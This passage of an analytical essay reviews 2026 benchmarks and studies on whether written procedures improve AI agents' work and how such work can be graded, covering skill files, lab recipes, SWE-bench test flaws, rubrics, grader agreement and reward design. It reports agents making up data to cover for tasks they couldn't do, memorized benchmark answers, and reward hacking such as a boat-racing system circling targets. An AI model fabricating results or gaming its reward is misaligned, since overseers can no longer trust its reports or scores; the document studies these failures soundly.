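A written policy loses its advantage if people treat it as complete. The compensation clause went through design, annotation and a second version of the benchmark, and the answer keys still recorded a defensible reading as an error. A simple precaution is to have two people answer the borderline cases separately, using only the policy, before anyone writes the key. Where they disagree, the company can amend the policy. If it prefers to leave the choice to whoever handles the case, the test should accept both answers, as Cao recommends.

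## Do agents perform better when the procedure is written down?

A written procedure could improve an agent's work or make that work easier for people to check, and it could do one without the other. For example, an agent that already knows how to process refunds may do no better when given the shop's refund policy, but the shop still needs the policy to check the agent's work. In 2026, several teams tested whether written procedures improve performance by running the same agent on the same task with and without the text.

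### Adding and removing skill files

The largest of these experiments used agent skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent can open while it works. A folder may also hold scripts, templates and worked examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Each combination attempted 87 tasks three times with skills and three times without. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. A program checked every result, so the scores don't depend on a grader's opinion.

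The table shows the results by field. The last column is the gain divided by the failure rate without skills, because a field with more failures has more room to improve.

| Field | Tasks | Passed without skills | Passed with skills | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
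| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Li and colleagues think the files helped most where the models' training data contained few examples of the procedure. Models have seen a lot of software, but much less on how to process a particular kind of scientific signal. This explanation is plausible, though some fields have only a handful of tasks. If it is right, the value of a written procedure depends on what the model has already learned, so a file that helps this year's model may do little for the next one.

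The average gain probably overstates how much a typical manual would help with a typical job, because the team building the benchmark rejected tasks on which the skill files made no measurable difference. The files also contained more than procedure. For the ten tasks with the largest gains, they often included ready-made scripts and details of the file format that the tests required. Gains that come from a working script don't show that an agent can follow written instructions.

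On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did slightly worse with the files. Usually, a file prescribed one elaborate method without explaining when a simpler one would do, and the agent gave up a better approach of its own. Long, comprehensive files raised the pass rate by only 0.7 points, compared with 21.5 for files of standard length. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, since those that need a long manual may be harder.

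Later experiments found smaller gains. *Skill∞* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, on 83 *SkillsBench* tasks. The model passed 45.5% without skills and 56.4% with the human-curated files. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier averages because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026). In *EngramBench* (2026), a full set of skills raised the share of test cases passed on four software tasks from 46.6% to 51.3%. Most of that gain came from one task, and another got slightly worse. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) tested skills on 15 hacking challenges that the agent solved 78% of the time without them. The fullest set added 8.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −6.8 to +24.6, so the true effect could be zero or quite large.

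In most of these tests, someone had already picked the right file for the task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that a deployed agent has to choose among the installed files itself, and that it often has memories of earlier work.

### A laboratory with and without its recipes

An experiment at Stanford University comes closer to isolating the effect of the written procedure, because the agent kept its software tools in both conditions. In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that measures tiny electronic devices at very low temperatures. It can consult recipes, written with lab members, that describe when to use a measurement, how to carry it out and how much evidence a conclusion needs. The agent's task was to work out how the sheets of carbon in a four-layer device were stacked. An expert had already measured the device and sealed his answer.

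Two recent Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, each did the job with the recipes and without them. With the recipes, both agreed with the expert, though Opus 5 was at first less confident. Without them, Opus 5 reached the wrong answer, and Fable 5 reached the right one but relied partly on claims its data didn't support. In each session without recipes, the expert judged two of the four lines of evidence behind the conclusion to be wrong.

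Both models chose sensible measurements with or without the recipes, but without them they stopped too soon, after about four hours of work. With the recipes, Fable 5 worked for 13 hours in one session and 14 in another. In an earlier trial on a three-layer device, the agent failed to find a signal that one of the possible structures should produce. Following the lab's written rules of evidence, it recorded the signal as unresolved instead of absent, because the measurement could not have detected it. It then made a different measurement and reached the same answer as the expert.

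The results of a few sessions on one device could be due to luck, so Gomez and colleagues also asked six models for a total of 300 designs of the main measurement, without running it. Designs made with the recipes scored higher on average and would have taken less time to run. A good written procedure can evidently still help a strong model, at least where a lab has its own standards for when to stop.

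### When the procedure matches the answer key

The largest gains come from a test that favours the written procedure. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) tests agents on questions about online orders, such as why part of an order was cancelled. The procedure is to find every shipment and warehouse job connected to the order, check the status of each, and look up the reason for any cancellation or error, which can take more than 25 steps. Having the procedure written down improved accuracy for 17 of the 19 models and slightly reduced it for the other two. GPT-5 rose from 35.7% to 84.7%, but Claude 4 Opus rose only from 26.5% to 34.7%.

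The researchers produced the answer key by running the same procedure as a script and saving the information it collected. They then scored agents on how much of that information they retrieved. An agent with the procedure therefore had a description of the information being scored, while an agent without it had to guess. Experts derived the procedure from real cases, so retrieving that information may well be the right way to resolve an order problem. But the test can't show whether another approach would have answered the customer's question just as well.

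Claude, Gemini and Qwen models also often stopped partway through the procedure, even though the instructions required them to check every shipment. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may finish more often.

### Can an agent write its own procedure?

Guan and colleagues also tested a second method, SupChain-ReAct, which runs the agent five separate times and takes the most common final answer. In each run, the agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools, a pattern known as ReAct. They describe the agent as creating its own procedure, but the method doesn't produce a written one. SupChain-ReAct beat the human-written procedure for all nine models they tried it on. Claude 4 Opus, for instance, reached 75.5%.

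The vote explains little of the gain. A single ReAct run got Claude 4 Opus to 70.4%, compared with 42.9% for the written procedure with five attempts. Reasoning after each result seems to have kept the agent working where it had previously stopped early. The researchers didn't combine ReAct with the human procedure, which might have done better than either. They also didn't try the method on GPT-5, which scored 84.7% with the human procedure, higher than any SupChain-ReAct score.

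Agents performed worse when they wrote their own instructions. Li and colleagues had three agents write skill files before starting each task, and their pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no files. Sometimes an agent never opened its file, spent effort on writing that it needed for the task, or followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded. *Skill∞* reports that GPT-6 Luna also did slightly worse with its own files (42.9%) than with none (45.5%).

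But software that revised the files repeatedly got GPT-6 Luna to 60.7%, higher than with the human-curated files. So a machine can produce a useful procedure, though apparently not from prior knowledge alone. The laboratory recipes were also revised repeatedly. A language model helped write them, and after each session a second agent proposed changes, which a person accepted or rejected.

### A safety document and a safety lead

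A written text may also make agents more careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of nine Claude agents, one manager and eight programmers, that built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching the required 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients would therefore cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss in order to save money.

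Teams generally missed more cases than a single agent running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The researchers then tried two remedies, separately and together. In one, the manager wrote a safety specification and gave it to all the programmers. In the other, the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and let that programmer change anyone's code.

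| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught, in points | Share of the gain explained by more testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Both | 32 | 62% |

The figures are estimates across all five models, and the document helped some much more than others. It didn't make the agents more likely to run the finished program on real data and notice that it was missing patients. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made each programmer more cautious about its own part. The lead had a different effect, because somebody now had the job of testing the whole system and fixing what was wrong. Another model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested, found and fixed problems. It had been given the outcome of each run, which may have biased its judgements, although it had to quote evidence.

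A second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The document and the lead each gave uneven results alone, and the combination was again the most reliable. The same was true when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, and there an independent ethics lead was enough to raise a team's ethics score above the single agent's.

The Michigan infection programme combined a written list with a person in charge, and this experiment separates the two. For the agents building the sepsis program, having someone in charge mattered more than having a document. An agent wrote that document for the occasion, so it was not codified practice in the usual sense. A hospital's established safety standard might have had a larger or smaller effect.

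### Procedures that agents follow badly

Agents' success still varies a great deal when they have a written procedure. *SOP-Bench* contains 2,411 tasks based on 13 procedures, and its 2026 edition reports results for 11 models from 2025 or earlier. Every agent received the procedure, so the benchmark can't show how much the text helped. Three experts rated each procedure from 1 to 10 for how hard it was to understand, how much it left ambiguous or unstated, and how much reasoning it required. The table gives the average rating and the best score any agent achieved.

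| Procedure | Tools | Experts' difficulty rating | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 6 | 4.33 | 100% |
| Warehouse package inspection | 12 | 4.67 | 69% |
| Dangerous goods | 5 | 5.00 | 87% |
| Sorting sellers' emails | 4 | 5.33 | 99% |
| Referral abuse, simple version | 3 | 6.33 | 98% |
| Aircraft inspection | 7 | 6.67 | 99% |
| Traffic spoofing | 6 | 6.83 | 86% |
| Content flagging | 4 | 7.67 | 60% |
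| Business verification | 8 | 8.33 | 58% |
| Video classification | 25 | 8.33 | 95% |
| Referral abuse, complex version | 6 | 8.67 | 98% |
| Customer service | 10 | 9.00 | 79% |
| Video annotation | 26 | 9.67 | 58% |

Agents tended to do worse on the procedures that the experts found harder. The rank correlation, calculated from the figures in the table, is −0.51, and the Pearson correlation is −0.41. With only 13 procedures, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.55 to be statistically significant, so this is suggestive at most. The experts' rating also combines ambiguity with two other kinds of difficulty, so the correlation can't show that ambiguity was the cause. The experts rated warehouse inspection as one of the easiest procedures, but no agent got more than 69% of it right. The best agents did equally well on the simple and complex versions of the referral procedure,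 although the complex version has twice as many tools and seven possible decisions instead of three.

The software around the model can matter more than the written procedure. On aircraft inspection, Claude 4 Opus succeeded on 45% of tasks with a simple tool-calling loop and 97% with ReAct, using the same procedure. On video annotation, adding 20 irrelevant tools to the six that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed cut its success rate from 37% to 20.8%. The video annotation result covers only one model and one procedure, but it suggests that a company should check what else it gave the agent before concluding that its manual is at fault.

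Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SOP-Maze*, looked more closely at how agents go wrong. They took 397 tasks from 23 business scenarios at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, with instructions that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning, one of the best models they tested, got 131 tasks exactly right, or 33%. The researchers chose cases that business users had found troublesome, so ordinary work would probably have gone better. They sorted the errors into three types:

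- *Route blindness*: the model takes a wrong branch of the procedure or skips a step. This affected 151 of Claude's answers. Models often wrongly decided that they had already met the condition for moving on.
- *Conversational fragility*: the model misunderstands the customer. This affected 149 answers. In one case a customer threatened to complain but later decided to let it go, and models still treated the complaint as active.
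- *Calculation errors*: the model gets a time or a sum wrong. This affected 60 answers.

An answer could contain more than one type of error. To find the causes, the researchers took one scenario for each type and gradually removed the surrounding material. Claude correctly worked out how long a customer had waited for a reply 40% of the time in the full task, and 90% of the time when asked for the calculation alone. So Claude could do the arithmetic, but did it badly while also keeping track of the rest of the procedure. Choosing the right route also became much easier once the question involved only one rule.

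By contrast, models recognised sarcasm only about 70% of the time even without the rest of the procedure. A rule for handling annoyed customers is useful only if the agent can tell when a customer is annoyed, which people mostly learn to do without a manual. Improving the procedure can't give an agent this skill, although using a better model might.

### Why scores from different fields don't settle the question

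A simple comparison of agents' scores in codified and tacit fields can't isolate the effect of written procedure, because the scores differ for too many other reasons. Benchmark builders usually choose tasks that current models find hard, so a low score may reflect the choice of tasks more than the field. Training data also differs between fields. Without skill files, the *SkillsBench* agents' pass rate was about twice as high on software tasks as on finance tasks, but this doesn't show that programming has more settled procedures, because models have much more public code to learn from.

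Grading is also a problem, because people have to judge whether an agent's reasoning is sound, whereas a program can check whether it retrieved the right order number. When a second expert regraded part of the laboratory agent's reasoning, the two experts agreed on only 65% of the items. Disagreement this frequent limits the score of even an excellent agent, as it limited MYCIN's.

Giving people and agents the same tasks helps show whether an agent does badly because the field is hard or because the agent is weak. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 professionals to do 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and compared them with four agents. The agents were much faster but produced worse work, and sometimes made up data to cover for what they couldn't do. They also wrote programs for nearly everything, including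 design tasks that people did by eye. An agent's score may therefore depend as much on how well the task can be done in code as on whether the procedure is written down.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) makes a broader claim, that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The experiments above can't confirm that the gap is growing, because they compare conditions at one time, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. Agents have improved at open-ended work. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge finished freelance projects, the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. But agents may have improved even faster at verifiable work, which would have widened the gap.

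A fair test would follow the same models over time on pairs of tasks that people find about equally hard, where a program can check only one task in each pair. It would also have to allow for disagreement among graders, which could make progress on open-ended work look slower than it is. Even a clear result would be about whether work can be checked, not whether its procedure is written down. Mathematical discovery is verifiable but has no written procedure, so faster improvement on verifiable work wouldn't show that writing down the steps makes agents better at it.

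## How can an agent's work be checked where practice is unwritten?

Testing the result is by far the most reliable way to check an agent's work where it is possible. Mathematics has a reliable test of this kind, but most professional work with unwritten practices does not. For that work, a company can ask experts to judge the finished product, or it can get practitioners to write down more of what they know and check the agent against that. Researchers have tried all three methods on recent models.

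### Proofs a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic, regardless of who found the proof or how. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, runs to more than 100 pages, and very few people could check all of it.

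Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. If it left out the word "positive", it would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the kernel would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is too weak, such as one covering only n = 3, is more dangerous because the kernel would correctly accept a proof of it. The statement fits on one line, so a mathematician can check it in a minute, but nobody can write a similar formal statement of "this is good strategic advice".

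### Tests that reject correct code

Software has a weaker version of this check. A test runs code and compares the result with the expected one, so it covers only the cases that somebody thought of. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses tests to score agents on problems that people reported and later fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change makes a set of failing tests succeed without breaking any others. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

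OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% the tests were too narrow. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, and its tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. An agent that solved the problem but chose another name failed. In another 18.8% the tests were too wide. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one.

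OpenAI chose these problems because a model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that failed those 82 and solved the rest would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models passed faulty tests anyway, apparently because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes, so passing a task like this is better evidence of memorization than of skill.

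Code can also pass the tests and still be unacceptable to the project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by agents between 2024 and 2025 and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them, so METR raised the agents' acceptance rates by dividing them by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

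Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others ignored the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after a review. The 68% also shows how much expert judgement varies, although the maintainers may have rejected some changes because they didn't have the project's usual automatic checks.

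### Would a maintainer merge it?

The maintainers' standards were partly unwritten, so Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, paid for a benchmark in which maintainers write them down one task at a time. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers from 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task. They marked a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse any change that failed it, and such a change scores zero. Any other change is scored by the weights of the criteria it meets.

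In one task, the agent has to route every warning in a C++ program through a new function called LOG_WARNING. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same output either way. But if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its messages, the first line of each of these warnings would go to the new place and the rest would still go to the old one. The maintainer had made this problem a blocker, so the change failed, though it would have passed a test of the program's current behaviour.

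Before accepting a task, Lu and colleagues require its author to try to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then write a good solution that differs from the official one and see whether it fails. These exercises are meant to catch bad solutions that pass and good solutions that fail, the two kinds of error that METR and OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. That figure is an average score, not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge. A change that clears every blocker can still lose points, so the share that cleared them all must be at least as high as the average score. Tests and model judges, not maintainers, checked the changes against the criteria.

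### How a rubric works

FrontierCode's criteria are a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading work. A financial analysis or a lesson plan can't be run like a program, so its rubric has to cover nearly everything. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance benchmark with 1,346 professional tasks, shows one way to write such a rubric. An expert submits a task from their own work with a model answer. A language model drafts the criteria, and an expert rewrites them so that each covers one specific point and a grader can mark it true or false. The expert then gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 10, and a second expert in the same field reviews the list.

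The score is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

S = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and xᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The table uses invented weights to apply the formula to two answers to the exam question about entering the European market.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
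|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes the market correctly | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Notes the threat from established competitors | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Discusses when entry would break even | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Flags regulatory risk | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clearly recommends entering or deferring | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 30 | 22/30 = 73% | 21/30 = 70% |

Answer A wins even though it got the size of the market wrong, and its break-even date and recommendation probably depend on that number. One remedy is to make the market size a blocker, as FrontierCode would. *JADE*, a method for grading business research reports, is more precise. It checks a report's claims and gives no credit for conclusions that depend on false ones. If A's break-even date and recommendation both depend on the wrong market size, its score falls to 9 of the 30 points, or 30%. The grader then has to work out which conclusions depend on which claims, and a report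 doesn't always make that clear.

*Xpertbench* reports scores for five professional fields, based on a sample of 245 tasks. The table shows the two models that scored best. Both are from early 2026, and newer models have since overtaken them.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social sciences | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| Finance | 73.3% | 84.7% |
| Law | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Education | 58.0% | 59.3% |
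| Engineering and applied sciences | 49.6% | 42.8% |

These are average shares of the available points, so a score of 83% doesn't mean the model completed 83% of the tasks. It also doesn't follow that models are better at history than at engineering, because different experts wrote the criteria in each field, and the engineers may have set harder tasks or stricter criteria. The ByteDance team kept only tasks with clear criteria for success and dropped those that depended on subjective preference. The benchmark therefore covers professions that rely on judgement but leaves out some of the work in which judgement matters most.

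### How often graders agree

A rubric is useful only if different graders give the same answer similar marks. The simplest measure is how often they agree, but two people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two consultants each accept or reject the same 100 reports:

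| | Second accepts | Second rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accepts | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| First rejects | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 65 reports. If one accepted 60% of reports at random and the other 55%, they would both accept 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% and both reject 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, so they would agree on 51% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.65 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.29. The same calculation gives only about 0.18 for MYCIN's blinded evaluators, who agreed 59.1% of the time.

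Correcting for chance agreement matters most for criteria that nearly every answer meets. Two graders who each accept 90 reports out of 100 would agree on 82 by chance, so 84% agreement gives a kappa of 0.11. A benchmark that reports only the 84% makes its graders look far more reliable than they are.

Experts are expensive, so most large benchmarks use a language model to apply the rubric. For *Xpertbench*, the model first sees how an expert graded another answer to the same task, and why. *Xpertbench* compared the model's preferences between answers with those of experts and reported a score of 52%, which is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. If there were no ties, the model agreed with the experts 76% of the time. That is useful for ranking models across hundreds of tasks, but a client would not want to rely on it to accept or reject a single report. The score also combines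 all the fields, so it can't show whether the model grades legal work more accurately than lesson plans.

*ProfBench*, a 2025 benchmark from NVIDIA, makes it easier to test models that mark answers against criteria. Experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting marked more than 7,000 pairs of answers and criteria, and anyone can compare a model's marks with theirs.

More elaborate methods of automated grading don't seem to help. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods on essays, biology answers and attempts to get harmful replies from a model. Giving the grading model the whole rubric in a single prompt worked best. It brought scores closer to the experts' than the baseline graders did, by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria and scoring them separately did worse.

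The single prompt did at least as well as non-experts and cost less than a thousandth as much. But the human comparison was a small pilot, and matching a non-expert is a low standard for judging a merger plan. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark builders to first check their automated graders against experts in the field.

### Comparing the work with a professional's

An expert may recognise good work without being able to list what makes it good, so one way to check work is to have the expert choose the better of two pieces. In OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, professionals from 44 occupations compare a colleague's work with a model's without knowing which is which. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts about 66% of the time. OpenAI describes using trained reviewers as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

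The Remote Labor Index applies the same idea to projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare the agent's finished files with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

The best agent's score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported an intermediate score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic later published the 41.3% for Fable 5.2, along with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise may come from better software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety improved when it tested Fable 5. Still, the improvement is very large, and no one had written a procedure for most of this work.

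This kind of comparison is good for testing an agent but poor for checking its daily work. A company that uses an agent to design a brochure has no professional version to compare it with, and if it paid for one, it wouldn't need the agent's. Rubrics have a similar problem if each task needs its own, because few clients will spend 40 hours writing criteria for a report they need tomorrow. A company can grade a sample of past jobs to estimate how often the agent fails, but it won't know whether today's report is one of the failures.

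### Writing the practice down first

A company can try to recover the unwritten rules instead of judging each result. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRAXIS* for software projects whose programmers follow conventions they have never documented. In one project, the search tool adds standard wording to each query before comparing it with stored documents. The documents need the same wording, but nothing in the code explains this. An agent that left it out wrote code that ran without errors but made the search results worse.

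The method has the agent practise on code that already works. The software picks a function, deletes its contents and has the agent rewrite it. It then runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent gets up to three rounds of corrections, and then a model turns the differences into short rules. Each rule records when it applies, what it requires, where the evidence came from and how reliable it seems. Whenever an agent later opens that part of the code, the software automatically shows it the rule, because an agent won't search for a convention it doesn't know about.

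Two engineers sorted a sample of 75 recovered rules. About 35% were business rules specific to the project, 24% concerned how to use its components, 23% covered what those components require of each other, and 15% dealt with errors. With these rules, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 42 of 131 tasks, up from 25. It solved 36 with rules that a model had extracted by reading the code without practising. These figures suggest that reading recovered about two-thirds of the benefit, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that such knowledge can't be recovered by reading. The gains varied a lot between models. GPT-5.5 went from 16% to 43%, while Qwen3.6-Plus gained less than two points.

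Even with the rules, the DeepSeek agent failed 89 of the tasks. The method also needs a correct function to compare with, so it recovers unwritten rules only where a good outcome check already exists. A consulting firm, for example, could delete the middle of an old strategy and have an agent rewrite it, but it couldn't test both versions on the same market.

Interviews with experts can bring out unwritten practice. For *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026), Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues interviewed two experts at Siemens for 60 to 90 minutes each about making charts from engineering simulations. One gave rules with clear conditions, such as checking first whether the simulation had settled on a stable result, and the team turned these into code. The other gave design advice, such as using dashed lines for results that had not settled and showing no more than two variables,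 and the team put this in the model's prompt.

Twelve evaluators rated the charts for five tasks from 0 to 3. The agent averaged 2.60, compared with 0.85 for the same kind of model with only manuals and code examples. All 12 gave full marks to its chart of an electric motor's progress, a type of chart that the written advice covered closely. They disagreed much more about a chart of the trade-offs between battery designs, which averaged 2.00. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also graded the charts and gave the agent 3 every time, so it missed the weakness that divided the human evaluators.

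The agent had most trouble deciding what was worth showing. A human expert's chart of the battery designs made it obvious that one unusual design used aluminium for most parts and had no battery glue. The agent's chart was tidy but didn't highlight that design. The expert's advice on line styles was easy to write down, but noticing that the missing glue matters takes knowledge of batteries and of what the engineer is trying to decide.

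The expert stated the design advice in an interview, although Ulan uulu and colleagues call it tacit. Most of the PRAXIS rules also fit on a line or two once somebody has found them. In Cowan and colleagues' terms, this is knowledge that people could articulate but hadn't, and both projects are good evidence that a lot of such knowledge exists. They are weaker evidence about skills that people can't put into words. Siemens also relied on one expert for each subject, so it could have the same problem as the Dipmeter Advisor, whose builders learned late that their expert worked differently from others.

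### Keeping the new text current

Written rules need maintenance. PRAXIS automates this by adjusting each rule's reliability score after every task in which the agent received it. A score of 0.80 rises to 0.84 after a success and falls to 0.64 after a failure. The software hides rules that score below 0.70, so one failed task can hide a correct rule even if the agent failed for some other reason. This method again requires an outcome check to determine whether each task succeeded.

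*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a more manual approach. Vasilopoulos, a chemist by training, used Claude Code to build a multiplayer simulation with 108,000 lines of code. Whenever the agents repeated a kind of mistake, he had the explanation written into a permanent instruction file. After 70 days, these files totaled about 26,000 lines, nearly a quarter the length of the program. Agents in 74 sessions consulted the document on saving players' progress, and no bugs in saving appeared. There was no comparison project, so other factors may have helped prevent those bugs.

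The AI updated the documents when Vasilopoulos told it to. He treats inconsistent work from an agent as a sign that a document is missing or out of date. That will catch some problems, but not an outdated rule that the agents follow consistently. Someone who knows how the work has changed still has to read the documents.

### If models can learn without a text

In 2014 the economist David Autor used Polanyi's paradox, the difficulty of automating what people can't put into words, to explain why computers had replaced some workers and not others. Models that learn from examples can get around this difficulty, as they did with recognizing faces. On this view, a company that writes down its experts' knowledge is repeating the mistake made with expert systems, and should instead collect examples of good work or wait for a better model.

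The Remote Labor Index supports this view, at least for doing the work. Agents got much better at animation and design without anyone first codifying those trades. The gains from PRAXIS and the Siemens interviews may also shrink as models improve, although even a very capable model can't learn a company's private conventions from public data.

Training a model to do the work does not by itself provide a way to check it. A model trained on good strategy reports can write another, but the client still has to find out whether the new one is good. A second model could learn to grade reports from experts' past marks, but it would also learn the experts' mistakes, and where they disagree it would have no settled answer to learn. If both models learned from similar examples, they may also overlook the same things, and then a high grade would not be independent evidence that the report is good.

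Autor noted that some researchers expected machine learning to be right on average while missing many of the most important exceptions. Nobody can tell from an average score which cases those are. At an automation rate of 41.3%, almost three-fifths of the projects fell short of the professional's work, and a person had to look at the files to tell which ones. People mostly learn to judge such work by doing it, so a firm that gives all its junior work to agents may eventually have nobody who can grade it.

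## Does a written procedure make the training reward easier to specify?

Training puts much more pressure on a score than testing does. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times. It then works out how far each attempt's reward, Rᵢ, lies above or below the average for the group:

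Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation

The result, Aᵢ, is called the advantage. Training makes the words and tool calls in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

Repeating this thousands of times can turn a small flaw in the score into a habit. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

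### Four rewards for one refund

Suppose a customer is owed $60 under the shop's refund rule, which requires an identity check before any refund. An agent makes three attempts at the task:

- *Trace A*: the agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, refunds $60 and sends a one-line message.
- *Trace B*: the agent looks up the order, refunds $60 and only then checks the customer's identity. It apologises and explains when the money will arrive.
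- *Trace C*: the agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, apologises and promises the money within three days. It never issues the refund.

The shop could score these attempts in at least four ways.

*Outcome only*: R = u, where u is 1 if the right refund went out and 0 if it didn't.

The *outcome minus a penalty* reward is R = u − λv, where u is the outcome, v is the number of rules the agent broke, and λ is the penalty for each. The table uses λ = 0.5.

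With a *rubric* reward, R = S, the same weighted share of criteria met that graders use to score a report. Here the criteria are that the agent issues the right refund (weight 4), checks the customer's identity (3), explains what happens next (2), and apologises (1).

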